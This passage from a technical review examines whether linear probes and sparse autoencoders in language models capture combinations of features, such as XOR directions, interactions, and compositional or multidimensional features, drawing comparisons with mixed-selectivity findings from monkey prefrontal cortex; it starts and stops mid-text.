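Other researchers questioned the experiment because some of the control probes scored well below 50%, which random guessing would not produce. Marks traced these scores to how the data were split. Suppose 100 statements mention India and half are true. If 43 of the 80 in the training set are true, only 7 of the 20 in the test set are, so a probe that learns to associate India with truth will be right 35% of the time. The main result does not depend on this flaw. A statement and its negation have the same speaker but opposite XOR labels, so a probe that memorized cities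 would do worse on the XOR of speaker and negation.

In a larger follow-up, Marks used 10,000 texts generated by a LLaMA model. Each continued with either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". The scores far below 50% disappeared.

To check whether XOR directions arise by chance in any large network, Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B within each parameter, repeated the probing, and concluded that the directions do not arise by chance. One critic objected that a shuffled network lacks the general-purpose representations from which such directions might arise. Another critic passed vectors of +1 and −1 through randomly initialized ReLU networks and found that XORs became readable if the features were represented redundantly. The shuffling experiment therefore rules out only the simplest version of the chance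 explanation.

A partial replication on a different model used Amazon product reviews, again prefixed with "Alice" or "Bob". Probes classified the speaker and the sentiment with more than 90% accuracy, but the XOR of the two with at most 75%. OR agrees with XOR in three of the four combinations of feature values, so a probe can reach 75% without any interaction between the features. In another test, on the small model Pythia-70M, accuracy exceeded 75% only in the last layer, at training step 16,000. The claim therefore does not hold for every model and pair of features, and the baseline for an XOR probe should be 75% rather than 50%.

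### Why other probes still generalize

A probe for *a* trained only on inputs without *b* learns the conditional direction, which combines the main effect of *a* with the interaction between *a* and *b*. The interaction changes sign when *b* is present, so if the main effect and interaction vectors are equally long, their contributions to the probe's output cancel and accuracy falls to 50%.

Probes often generalize in practice, although this argument implies that they almost never should, since every training set holds constant some features that vary elsewhere. Marks's probe for truth, trained on Alice's statements, worked on Bob's, but it transferred poorly from plain statements to negated ones, where truth and polarity are known to interact.

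Shah replied that features derived from others are less salient than basic ones, meaning that activations vary less along their directions. This can reconcile the two findings because they depend on different ratios. An XOR is readable if the interaction is large compared with the scatter within cells, while a probe for *a* transfers if the interaction is small compared with the main effect of *a*. The table shows both accuracies for a main effect of length 1, assuming that the terms are at right angles and the scatter is normal and equal in every direction.

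| Length of interaction | XOR along the interaction, scatter 0.5 | Transfer of *a*, scatter 0.5 | XOR along the interaction, scatter 0.1 | Transfer of *a*, scatter 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 98% | 84% | 100% |
| 0.33 | 75% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 98% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

When there is little scatter, an interaction a third as long as the main effect gives a nearly perfect XOR probe without visibly harming transfer. Marks's plots fit this account, since negation and speaker varied mainly along the first and third principal components, two of the directions in which the activations vary most, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth component onwards.

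A short interaction can still make a probe fail if the scatter along it is also small, because an ordinary probe without a penalty on large weights relies most on the directions with the highest ratio of signal to scatter. Suppose the interaction has length 0.33 and scatter 0.1, while the main effect has length 1 and scatter 0.5. A probe trained where *b* is absent will then rely mainly on the interaction and be right only 4% of the time where *b* is present, whereas the difference in means, computed from the same training data, will be right 96% of the time.

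Regularization, which penalizes large weights, should also favour the more salient direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares probes with and without this penalty by intervening on the directions they find. Probes whose penalty was chosen using intervention results were largely faithful to what the network used, and they pointed in directions of high variance.

Marks and Shah disagreed about why basic features would be more salient. Marks thought that a model might need to track which features are basic, since some combinations are important enough to deserve a strong signal of their own. Shah thought this was unnecessary, because training would put more resources into whatever is useful. An XOR with "not" might be useful, for example, because negation reverses the meaning of a sentence. Marks considered the XOR of "contains the word true" and "contains the word banana" a clearer case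 of a useless feature.

### Useful and incidental combinations

XOR directions could be a by-product of circuits that networks learn for other purposes. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how this happens in a small network trained to compute AND for every pair of 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time. The network had 1,000 ReLU neurons for 4,950 pairs. Each neuron had one of two weights for every input, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no apparent pattern, rather than being assigned to particular pairs.

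For any two inputs, the neurons therefore form four classes. If each neuron also has a bias of 0.05 and the other inputs are ignored, the outputs are:

| Inputs that are on | *P*: both weights positive | *Q*: only the first positive | *R*: only the second positive | *S*: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
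| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A later layer can compute AND as 4(*P* + *S* − *Q* − *R*). Newgas points out that other weighted sums of the same four classes give every other function of the two inputs. For example, XOR can be computed as 6.67(*Q* + *R* − 2*S*), and the first input alone as 4*P* + 2.67*Q* − 4*R* − 2.67*S*. The Euclidean norm of the XOR weights is about 2.4 times as large. Training a probe with a penalty on large weights will therefore favour the single input when both fit the training data, which would explain why XORs can be readable without making other probes less accurate.

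The circuit forms only when inputs are sparse. With ten or more of the 100 inputs on at once, the network began to learn cruder solutions, such as an output proportional to the sum of the two inputs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) found a different arrangement in small networks trained on logical formulas. A group of neurons computes each AND, and groups for different pairs share neurons. Every neuron in a group applies ReLU to *x* + *y* − *b*, where *b* is a bias. Here too, a probe could read XOR by combining the AND with the original inputs, if the same activation contains both. The small interactions that ReLU networks form from additive data are another incidental source of feature combinations.

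Random connections can also produce interactions. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (2016) describes simulations of 1,000 units in which 99.9% showed a significant interaction between the choice made and the phase of the task. Interactions can therefore be common without serving a specific purpose, though a significance test can detect very small ones.

Other XORs are useful. In one navigation task, the XOR of a remembered cue and what the animal currently saw gave the direction of the reward. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports that neurons carrying this XOR were spread across the posterior cortex, and that the animals needed activity in a network of visual, parietal and retrosplenial areas to perform accurately. But silencing a whole area also removes the cue and the visual information, so the experiment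 does not isolate the XOR's contribution.

Interactions may also make a representation more reliable, even if no later computation needs the XOR. Suppose two main effects at right angles each have a squared length of 1/2. Changing one label then moves the cell mean by a squared distance of 2. If the same total squared length is divided equally among the two main effects and an interaction at right angles to both, the squared distance between every pair of cell means is 2.67, so noise is less likely to confuse them. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) argues that brains use mixed codes for this reliability, and tests the idea on neurons recorded while monkeys tracked two unrelated features whose combination the task did not require.

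These explanations lead to different predictions. If XORs are incidental, they should exist for most pairs of strongly represented features, regardless of the task, and removing an XOR direction should change the probe's reading but not the model's answer. Tiwari and colleagues observed this pattern for SAE features that aligned with their truth probe but had little influence on the output. If an XOR is useful, it should be stronger in models trained on tasks that require it, and removing it should harm mainly those tasks. If XORs improve reliability, removing them should make the original features easier to confuse under noise. Marks did not intervene on LLaMA-2-13B, so the probing results fit all three explanations.

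One suggestion in the debate was that networks compute many combinations of features before it is clear which will be needed, and could drop the rest after learning a task. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* recorded 376 neurons over successive sessions as monkeys learned to predict a reward from the XOR of a colour and a shape. The activity occupied fewer dimensions as the monkeys learned, which fits this suggestion.

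### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to more than one aspect of a task. The mixing is linear if the effects add and nonlinear if they interact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an artificial neuron can also respond to several features, just because the features' directions, though orthogonal, don't line up with individual neurons.

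In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues studied 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and later had to recognize or recall the sequence. Four possible first objects, three possible second ones and two tasks gave 24 conditions. The researchers added noise to each neuron's activity so that its average response was the same for both tasks. They could still decode the task from the population, because the neurons still responded differently to particular combinations of task and objects. Comparing each neuron's average responses in the two tasks would have missed this information.

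The researchers then estimated how many yes-or-no classifications of the 24 conditions a linear readout could perform. With enough neurons, including artificial ones resampled from the recordings, the number approached all 2<sup>24</sup> (about 17 million) possible classifications. The activity of simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of a condition spanned fewer than 8 dimensions, compared with 24 for the recorded activity.

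When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the dimensionality fell, although both objects remained as easy to decode as on correct trials. This difference in dimensionality disappeared when the researchers subtracted the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but not when they subtracted the linear part. This suggests that the monkeys needed the combinations to do the task, though a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the lower dimensionality.

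### Training in one condition and testing in another

When activity is high-dimensional because every combination of features has its own unrelated pattern, a linear readout can learn any classification, but what it learns in one condition does not generalize to others. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) measures these two properties separately. Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of linear decoders over all ways of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. Cross-condition generalization performance is the accuracy of a decoder on conditions absent from its training data, such as a decoder for *a* trained where *b* = 0 and tested where *b* = 1.

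Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with four points. If the points form a square, decoders for *a* and *b* transfer perfectly, but no linear decoder can read the XOR. If the points are placed randomly in a high-dimensional space, linear decoders can read every combination of *a* and *b*, but none of them transfer. A moderately distorted square allows both. In the four-cell formula, random positions make the main effects and the interaction about equally long, which is the case where, by Marks's argument, accuracy should be 50%.

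An XOR probe and a transfer test together therefore reveal more than either alone:

| XOR of *a* and *b* | Probe for *a* in the new condition | Likely structure |
|---|---|---|
| Not readable | Accurate | The effects of *a* and *b* approximately add up |
| Readable | Accurate | There is an interaction, but it is shorter than the main effect of *a* |
| Readable | Near chance | The two are about equally long |
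| Readable | Reversed | The interaction is longer |

The same test applies to the XOR. A probe for the XOR trained at one value of *b* will transfer to the other value only if the interaction is longer than the main effect of *a*. The test can therefore distinguish basic features from derived ones without relying on the analyst's choice of labels. For the Othello network, it would identify ownership, rather than colour, as the basic feature.

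Changing *b* may shift all the scores up or down if the main effect of *b* overlaps with the probe's direction. Accuracy can then fall to 50% even though the examples remain in the right order. This shift doesn't affect the AUC, so the AUC is better for diagnosing an interaction.

Bernardi and colleagues used both measures on 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. Monkeys learned which response and reward went with each of four images, under two sets of rules that switched without warning. This gave eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. Before an image appeared, decoders for the current set of rules transferred to new conditions in all three areas. After it appeared, a decoder could still identify the rules from activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but transfer there had fallen to chance.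 When the monkeys made errors, transfer was 0.07 to 0.11 lower in the three areas, while ordinary decoding did not change significantly.

They also trained an artificial network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each was odd or even and whether it was above 4. In the second hidden layer, linear decoders could read all 35 divisions of the digits almost perfectly, but only the decoders for the two trained divisions transferred better than chance. The untrained divisions include the XOR of parity and size, which the network had no need to compute. This is the clearest demonstration that a readable XOR can be incidental, and that testing transfer can distinguish it from the features a network was trained to use.

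*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) applied these measures to language models in a task with a hidden context. When models successfully inferred the context, decoders for it transferred better between conditions, especially in higher layers. Decoding accuracy across all divisions of the conditions did not generally increase. As in the monkeys, successful inference was therefore associated with how the context was organized rather than with whether it could be decoded.

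### Storing features and reading them linearly

The number of combinations a probe can read also depends on how much an activation can hold. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one: linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, and linear accessibility, where a linear probe can recover each feature's value with a small error *ε*.

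If at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, an activation needs on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) entries for a nonlinear decoder to recover them. For linear probes, on the order of *k*² log *m* entries are enough, and Garg and colleagues prove that at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the number of entries needed with a nonlinear decoder, but roughly quadruples it with linear probes.

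The square comes from interference, because a probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. Each contribution must be below about *ε*/*k* to keep the total below *ε*. The overlap between random directions shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of entries, so reducing it to *ε*/*k* takes about (*k*/*ε*)² entries, multiplied by log *m* to cover all pairs of features. Adding a bias or a ReLU to the probe doesn't avoid the lower bound, which also applies when features are binary (present or absent).

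These formulas give a rough idea of how storing combinations affects size. With 1,000 features, 10 of them active at a time, storing the AND of every pair adds 499,500 features, of which only 45 are active at once. This raises the number of active features from 10 to 55, multiplying the formula for nonlinear decoding by about 11 and the sufficient size for linear reading by about 57. Also storing every AND of three features raises the factor for linear reading to about 840. A smaller size might be enough, because ANDs don't vary independently of the original features.

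Pairwise XORs need no further space, since a probe can compute them from the features and their ANDs. Giving each XOR a separate direction would take far more space, because an XOR is true whenever exactly one of its two features is active. With 10 of 1,000 features active, 9,900 pairwise XORs would be true at once.

Marks also noted that if the claim about XORs applied to the XORs themselves, a model would represent XORs of XORs, giving about 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of *n* features. A reader used a theorem by Forster to show that, if the features can occur in every combination, making all of these linearly readable takes at least about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B's activations have 5,120 dimensions, which would be enough for at most 24 features. The claim can therefore hold only for a limited set of XORs, which fits Shah's expectation that combinations of three or more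 features would be represented much more weakly than pairs.

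## Whether sparse autoencoders and probes separate known concepts

Researchers name the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) only after training, and these names can be misleading. A feature called "positive sentiment" might also respond to science, or respond only to positive sentences about science. Researchers can tell these cases apart by testing the feature on examples labelled for several concepts at once, whatever method produced the feature.

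### Four known concepts in generated sentences

Mueller and colleagues built their dataset for this purpose. The published version has 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (subject matter). By default, each value of a concept is equally common and the concepts are uncorrelated. To make two values correlate, such as "positive" and "science", they include more training sentences that have both, but keep the test set uncorrelated.

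Only the SAEs and probes learn from the correlated data. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stay frozen, so the correlations can't change how the models represent the concepts.

Mueller and colleagues compared linear probes with four types of SAE:

- ReLU SAEs, which pay a penalty for the total activity of their features.
- Top-K SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to zero.
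- SpADE SAEs, in which a feature's activity depends on the distance between the activation and a stored point.
- Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences.

They also tested publicly available SAEs trained on large collections of ordinary text.

### How closely features match concepts

The mean correlation coefficient measures how well single features match the concepts. For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues found the feature whose activation correlated most with the label in the training data, then measured that feature's correlation with the label on the test set. The score is the average of these test correlations over values and concepts, and 1 is a perfect match.

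Because the test labels are uncorrelated, a feature that mixes two concepts can't have a correlation of 1 with either. In a balanced two-by-two design, a feature equal to the sum of the sentiment and subject labels has a correlation of 0.71 with each. A feature that is active only for positive science sentences has a correlation of 0.58 with each.

Probes scored well above the SAEs up to a training correlation of 0.9. Among the SAEs, SSAEs and Top-K SAEs scored highest. The scores of probes and SpADE SAEs were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell, while those of SSAEs stayed steady up to the highest setting, a nominal correlation of 1.

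The SSAE result seems to conflict with the rule that no method can separate perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions. SSAEs do make such assumptions about how concepts shift between sentences, but a simpler explanation may be that the concepts weren't perfectly correlated in the training data. Mueller and colleagues write that sentiment stays evenly distributed outside science. If this also holds at the highest setting, the data still contain positive sentences about other subjects. The comparison is also uneven, because the SSAEs used each model's final layer and the other SAEs used a middle layer.

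Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods for finding known concepts. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts that nobody has thought to label.

### One concept per feature, many features per concept

To find out why the correlations fell short of 1, Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers on the features and recorded how important each feature was for predicting each concept. They then calculated four scores:

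- Disentanglement is high if each feature matters for only one concept.
- Completeness is high if each concept depends on only one feature.
- Informativeness is the accuracy with which a classifier can predict the concepts from all the features together.
- Explicitness is high if a simple classifier does this as well as a complex one.

The first two scores are each 1 minus an entropy. With four concepts, a feature has a disentanglement of 1 if it matters for only one concept, 0.5 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all four. Completeness is calculated the same way for each concept, across the features, so a concept that depends equally on 10 of 100 features has a completeness of 0.5.

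All the SAEs had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low completeness. Most features therefore tracked one concept, while each concept was spread over many features. Importance scores can exaggerate this spread, since a classifier may split importance among features that carry the same information. Mueller and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test by limiting how many SAE features a probe could use. Performance generally kept improving up to about 10 features.

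With ReLU SAEs, performance was still improving at 50 features. But these SAEs were hardly sparse. On Pythia-70M, more than 40% of their features were active on a typical input, compared with 0.2% for the SAE trained on ordinary text, so this result is weak evidence about SAEs as researchers normally use them.

### Steering one feature changes several concepts

Judging by these scores, changing one feature should change only one concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the best-matching feature for each concept value to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used a probe on the model's final layer to measure the effect on every concept value.

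Their selectivity score is a feature's effect on its own concept value divided by the sum of its effects on all values of the other three concepts. A score of 1 means the intended effect equals the sum of the side effects. The table gives average scores at two training correlations.

| SAE | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
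| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The sum covers seven to nine values, depending on the concept. With eight values, a score of 0.29 means the average side effect is about 43% as large as the intended effect, and a score of 0.84 means it is about 15% as large. Correlated training data can't be the main cause of the side effects, because selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 in four of the six cases.

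Steering might also fail because the feature that best detects a concept is not the one that controls it. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the features that had the most influence on the final probe. The effects were much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

The side effects did not come from interactions between features. Mueller and colleagues steered two features in the same run and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an *R*² between 0.98 and 1.00. A made-up example shows how features can have additive effects without being selective:

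| Feature steered | Change in log odds of "positive" | Change in log odds of "science" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +4 | +1 |
| Science | +0.5 | +3 |
| Both | +4.5 | +4 |

The two features don't interact here, but each changes both concepts. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a lack of interaction between two features is not enough to show that either is selective.

Additive side effects should be easier to correct than interactions. If effects are also proportional to steering strength, an analyst could add the "positive" feature and subtract a third of the "science" feature. In the example, this raises "positive" by 3.83 and leaves "science" unchanged. This correction requires knowing the side effects on every concept of interest, so the analyst again has to label several concepts.

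The experiment covers only four concepts in simple generated sentences, and the scores come from probes rather than from text the models wrote. But in *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in three larger models. They computed directions for 28 contrasts between languages, such as English and French. After they adjusted for covariance, most directions for contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, but adding one of these directions still changed the log odds of many other concepts. They caution that near-orthogonality can arise by itself in high-dimensional spaces after such an adjustment, so it is weak evidence of independence.

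### Changing one attribute of an entity

RAVEL, the earlier benchmark of Huang and colleagues, scores methods partly on selectivity. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each, such as country, language and time zone. In each test, the researchers use a method to give one entity an attribute of another, as in the earlier example of giving Paris the continent of Tokyo.

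The Cause score is the share of cases in which the model's answer about the chosen attribute changes to match the other entity. The Iso score is the share in which its answers about the remaining attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. An edit that does nothing has a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 1, and replacing everything about the entity gives roughly the reverse. Both edits have a final score of about 0.5, so only scores well above 0.5 show that a method has separated the attributes.

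Some of the attributes are logically connected. For example, a city's country determines its continent. To get a perfect score, a method would have to make the model place Paris in Japan when asked for its country and in Europe when asked for its continent. The edited activation would then represent a combination of attributes that no real city has. If a model works out the continent from the country, even an ideal method will fail this test.

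On Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues compared SAEs, probes, principal components and several methods trained with interventions. Their own method, Multi-task Distributed Alignment Search, performed best. It learns a rotation of the activation in which a few coordinates carry the target attribute, and is trained both to change that attribute and to preserve the others. This gave it an advantage over methods trained for only one of these goals, or for neither. The benchmark limits this advantage by testing on entities or prompt wordings absent from the method's training data.

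### Features built from conditional means

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used labels to construct a set of features that an SAE should be able to match. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Each prompt has three attributes: the name that appears once (here Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of them comes first.

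The feature for a value such as "the single name is Mary" is the mean activation over all prompts with that value, minus the mean over all prompts. Makelov and colleagues then approximate each activation as

overall mean + vector for the single name + vector for the repeated name + vector for the order

This is close to the decomposition into main effects without the interaction terms. The model could still do the task when the researchers replaced activations in the relevant attention heads with these approximations. They could also change one attribute in a controlled way by exchanging one vector for another, such as by subtracting the vector for Mary and adding the vector for another name.

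Makelov and colleagues also tried joint attributes, such as "the single name is Mary and comes first". These could in principle express more than the original three attributes, because a separate vector for every combination can include interactions. The resulting vectors approximated the original ones after a transformation similar to a change of variables, and they did no better in the tests. Interactions between names and order therefore seem to contribute little in these attention heads.

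Here, some SAEs trained on the task's own prompts allowed edits about as good as those made with the supervised features, a better result than the findings of Mueller and colleagues might suggest. These edits could exchange several SAE features at once. Mueller and colleagues changed only one at a time, which is a disadvantage if each concept is spread over about ten features. Makelov and colleagues also saw SAEs split what seemed to be one concept into many features.

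The supervised approach requires someone to identify the right attributes for every task. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) extends this approach by training a decoder for a set of concepts fixed in advance.

### Features that need more than one dimension

All these tests assume that a feature is a single direction, but some features may need a plane or a larger space. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when such a feature is more than a collection of simpler ones. Suppose it has two coordinates, *a* and *b*. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the coordinates makes at least one of these true:

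- *a* and *b* are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*,*b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*).
- *a* and *b* are never active on the same input.

A feature is irreducible if it can't be split into independent coordinates, such as latitude and longitude, or into features that don't occur together, such as dog breeds. Engels and colleagues suggest both examples.

The days of the week are irreducible if a model arranges them in a circle. A day's horizontal position then limits its vertical position to at most two values, and the two coordinates remain dependent however the circle is rotated. Since real data never fit the definition exactly, Engels and colleagues measure how much information one coordinate gives about the other at the rotation where this is lowest. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the result was 0.95 bits, more than for typical groups of SAE features.

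They found these circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions. An SAE could describe any point on a circle with a few directions, but several would often have to be active at once. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE learns many directions around the circle. Someone who looked at only one of these directions would see a feature for a particular day and miss the circle. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B confirmed that these models use the circles to calculate with days and months.

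Irreducibility concerns the joint distribution of the coordinates, whereas interaction concerns how labels combine to produce an activation. Suppose a network represents latitude along one direction and longitude along another, with no interaction. If the dataset contains towns spread evenly over a rectangular region, the two coordinates are independent, so the feature is reducible. If all the towns lie around the shore of a round lake, the same representation forms a ring and counts as irreducible. Researchers who call a feature irreducible therefore need to specify the data as well as the model.

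### Features for combinations

A network may have good reason to represent combinations. Suppose a picture shows a blue square and a red circle. Adding the directions for "blue", "square", "red" and "circle" gives the same result as for a red square and a blue circle. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe several ways around this problem. In one of them, the network multiplies the features of each object by a different matrix before adding them:

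*r* = *Ax* + *By*

where *x* and *y* are the feature vectors of the two objects. An SAE trained on such sums would find two directions for "blue", one for each object. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features and point out that they may have different effects on the output. Echoes would explain why concepts are spread over many features and why steering one of them has unexpected results, but this is still speculative.

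An SAE can also create combination features that the network doesn't use. With ten colours and ten shapes, it could learn 20 separate features and use two for each object, or learn 100 combinations and use one. If colours and shapes are either present or absent, both options reproduce the activations perfectly, but the penalty on total activity favours the combinations. For example, if the colour and shape directions are orthogonal and have length one, two separate features have a total activity of 2, while a single "blue square" feature has an activity of 1.41.

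*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes two related effects of training SAEs to be sparse. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several specific ones in a larger SAE. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive when a more specific one is active, because using both would make the representation less sparse. A "square" feature, for example, might respond to every square except blue ones. A researcher who looked only at its strongest activations would probably miss this exception.

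Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that large SAEs with suitable sparsity mostly recover basic features. They imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would also need a word for "no sidewalk", so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient. The argument depends on conflict cells, such as trees without sidewalks, because the combined word is only a problem if these cases sometimes occur.

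They prove that if activations are sparse sums of basic features, no other dictionary can describe them exactly with fewer active features per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features for some inputs. The proof assumes that the strengths of the features in each combination vary freely. Colours and shapes that are only present or absent don't meet this condition. Every blue square then has the same activation, so a single direction can reproduce it. If the depth of the blue varies independently of the shape's strength, one direction isn't enough.

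Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In SAEs with around 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger SAE. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across SAEs trained on different data, compared with at most 15% of principal components. In three hierarchies, including geography and species, the two largest SAE sizes recovered both general and specific concepts best. Some general features disappeared as the SAE grew and returned when it grew further, so splitting can be temporary.

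Matching features show that SAEs give repeatable results, but a feature for a common combination could also appear at every SAE size. The hierarchy results are better evidence that general concepts survive, because they come from comparing features with known labels.

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether SAE features combine in a simple way. If they do, the features active on "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", with features for "yellow" added. Bolik and colleagues placed one to five adjectives before a noun in 200 sets of phrases and compared the features active at the noun. Typically, 20 to 60% of the noun's original features became inactive, and the loss grew with each adjective.

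Absorption, in which a feature for yellow shovels would replace the one for shovels, is probably not the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it had similar losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. Most of these were now close to zero at the noun, rather than strongly suppressed.

Features can also switch off without any interaction in the network. If a feature has a strength of 0.2 and the adjective adds −0.3, the SAE's ReLU turns it off, although the change in the activation is purely additive. Bolik and colleagues doubt that such interference could explain losses of this size. Their measure counts weak and strong features equally, so it doesn't measure how much of the activation the lost features accounted for. It would also help to know how many features change after an edit that barely changes the meaning, such as replacing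 "a shovel" with "the shovel".

### A proposed component for interactions

If SAEs represent activations as sums of features, they might miss information that depends on products of features. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that networks use a separate code for how concepts combine, and adds a component to the SAE to capture it. The component has a linear part that takes a weighted sum of SAE features and a nonlinear part that multiplies pairs of them. On OpenLLaMA-3B, adding the component to a trained SAE reduced reconstruction error by 23%, and training the two together reduced it by 41%.

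Most of this improvement is linear and doesn't depend on interactions. When Claflin added the component to a trained SAE, the linear part made up 95.5% of the correction. This part is a weighted sum of features that the decoder already receives, so it could be merged into the decoder's weights. A gain from it therefore means that the decoder fitted poorly or lacked some features. The baseline was also weak, because it used only the 250 most active features. The correction reduced its error from 0.367 to 0.281, but the SAE as originally trained had an error of 0.136.

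Claflin trained the two parts jointly and measured how much each reduced the distortion of the model's output probabilities. The linear part alone reduced it by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. Claflin attributes about a sixth of the total improvement to the nonlinear part, but this figure describes its effect when used alone. Adding it to the linear part improves the reduction by only one percentage point.

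Claflin also ran a two-by-two experiment that crossed formal or informal language with emotional or neutral language. A second SAE decomposed the component's internal activity into 7,500 features. Claflin chose the feature that responded most strongly to differences between the four kinds of text, then changed its strength and measured the scores of four matching groups of words. The effect showed an interaction between formality and emotion (*p* = 0.027).

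This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single feature and a modest *p*-value. The cells in the test were also groups of output words, so an ordinary direction that raised the scores of "totally" and "literally", two of the informal emotional words, would affect one cell more than the others and produce an interaction without multiplying anything. The text that most strongly activated the second SAE's features, such as the word "that" and closing brackets, did not indicate what those features might represent.

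## Scaling to many features

Twenty features with two values each have 1,048,576 combinations, and any realistic dataset will contain almost none of them. However, an analyst rarely needs the mean activation for every combination. Main effects and pairwise interactions are far fewer, and a modest dataset is enough to estimate them. It is much harder to find out whether the omitted interactions among three or more features matter.

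### Counting terms instead of cells

A full decomposition has as many terms as there are cells, but most of them are interactions among many features. If interactions among three or more features don't matter, 20 features need only 211 terms: the overall average, 20 main effects and 190 pairwise interactions.

| Terms included | 20 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Average and main effects | 21 | 101 |
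| Pairs as well | 211 | 5,051 |
| Triples as well | 1,351 | 166,751 |
| Everything | 1,048,576 | about 10<sup>30</sup> |

The test of ICON with 100 concepts belongs in the first row, because ICON leaves out interactions.

When labels are coded −1 and +1 and the data are balanced, each term is the average, over all *N* examples, of the activation multiplied by the product of the labels in that term. For the interaction between sentiment and subject matter, this product is +1 in half of the examples and −1 in the other half, whatever the other 18 labels are. Every example therefore contributes to every term, and scatter within cells adds the same amount of noise to a main effect as to a ten-way interaction. In a dataset of 20,000 sentences, at least 98% of the cells are empty, but each of the four combinations of labels for any pair of features contains about 5,000 sentences.

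This argument fails when features are rare. Suppose two independent features are each present in 5% of 20,000 sentences. About 50 sentences will have both, and the estimate of their interaction will have about 28 times the sampling variance it would have with balanced data. About 720 balanced sentences would give an equally precise estimate. With three such features, only two or three sentences will have all of them. Some combinations are also impossible, such as a question that is a true statement, so collecting more data won't produce examples of them.

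More features also mean more tests. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 190 pairs with no interactions will produce nine or ten false positives on average, and testing 1,140 such triples will produce 57. An SAE with 20,000 features has about 200 million pairs, which would produce about 10 million false positives.

Labels also cost money, since labelling 20,000 sentences for 20 features takes 400,000 judgements. Cheap labels contain errors, which shrink the estimates of interactions more than those of main effects. If each label is wrong 5% of the time at random, the estimate of a main effect shrinks to 90% of its true length, a pairwise interaction to 81% and a three-way interaction to 73%.

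### Fractional designs

When each combination is expensive, researchers can test a chosen subset and accept some ambiguity. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, did this with five optional changes to a small language model, labelled G, M, S, E and H. Testing every combination would have meant training 32 versions. Sengupta trained the 16 in which the product of the five labels is +1:

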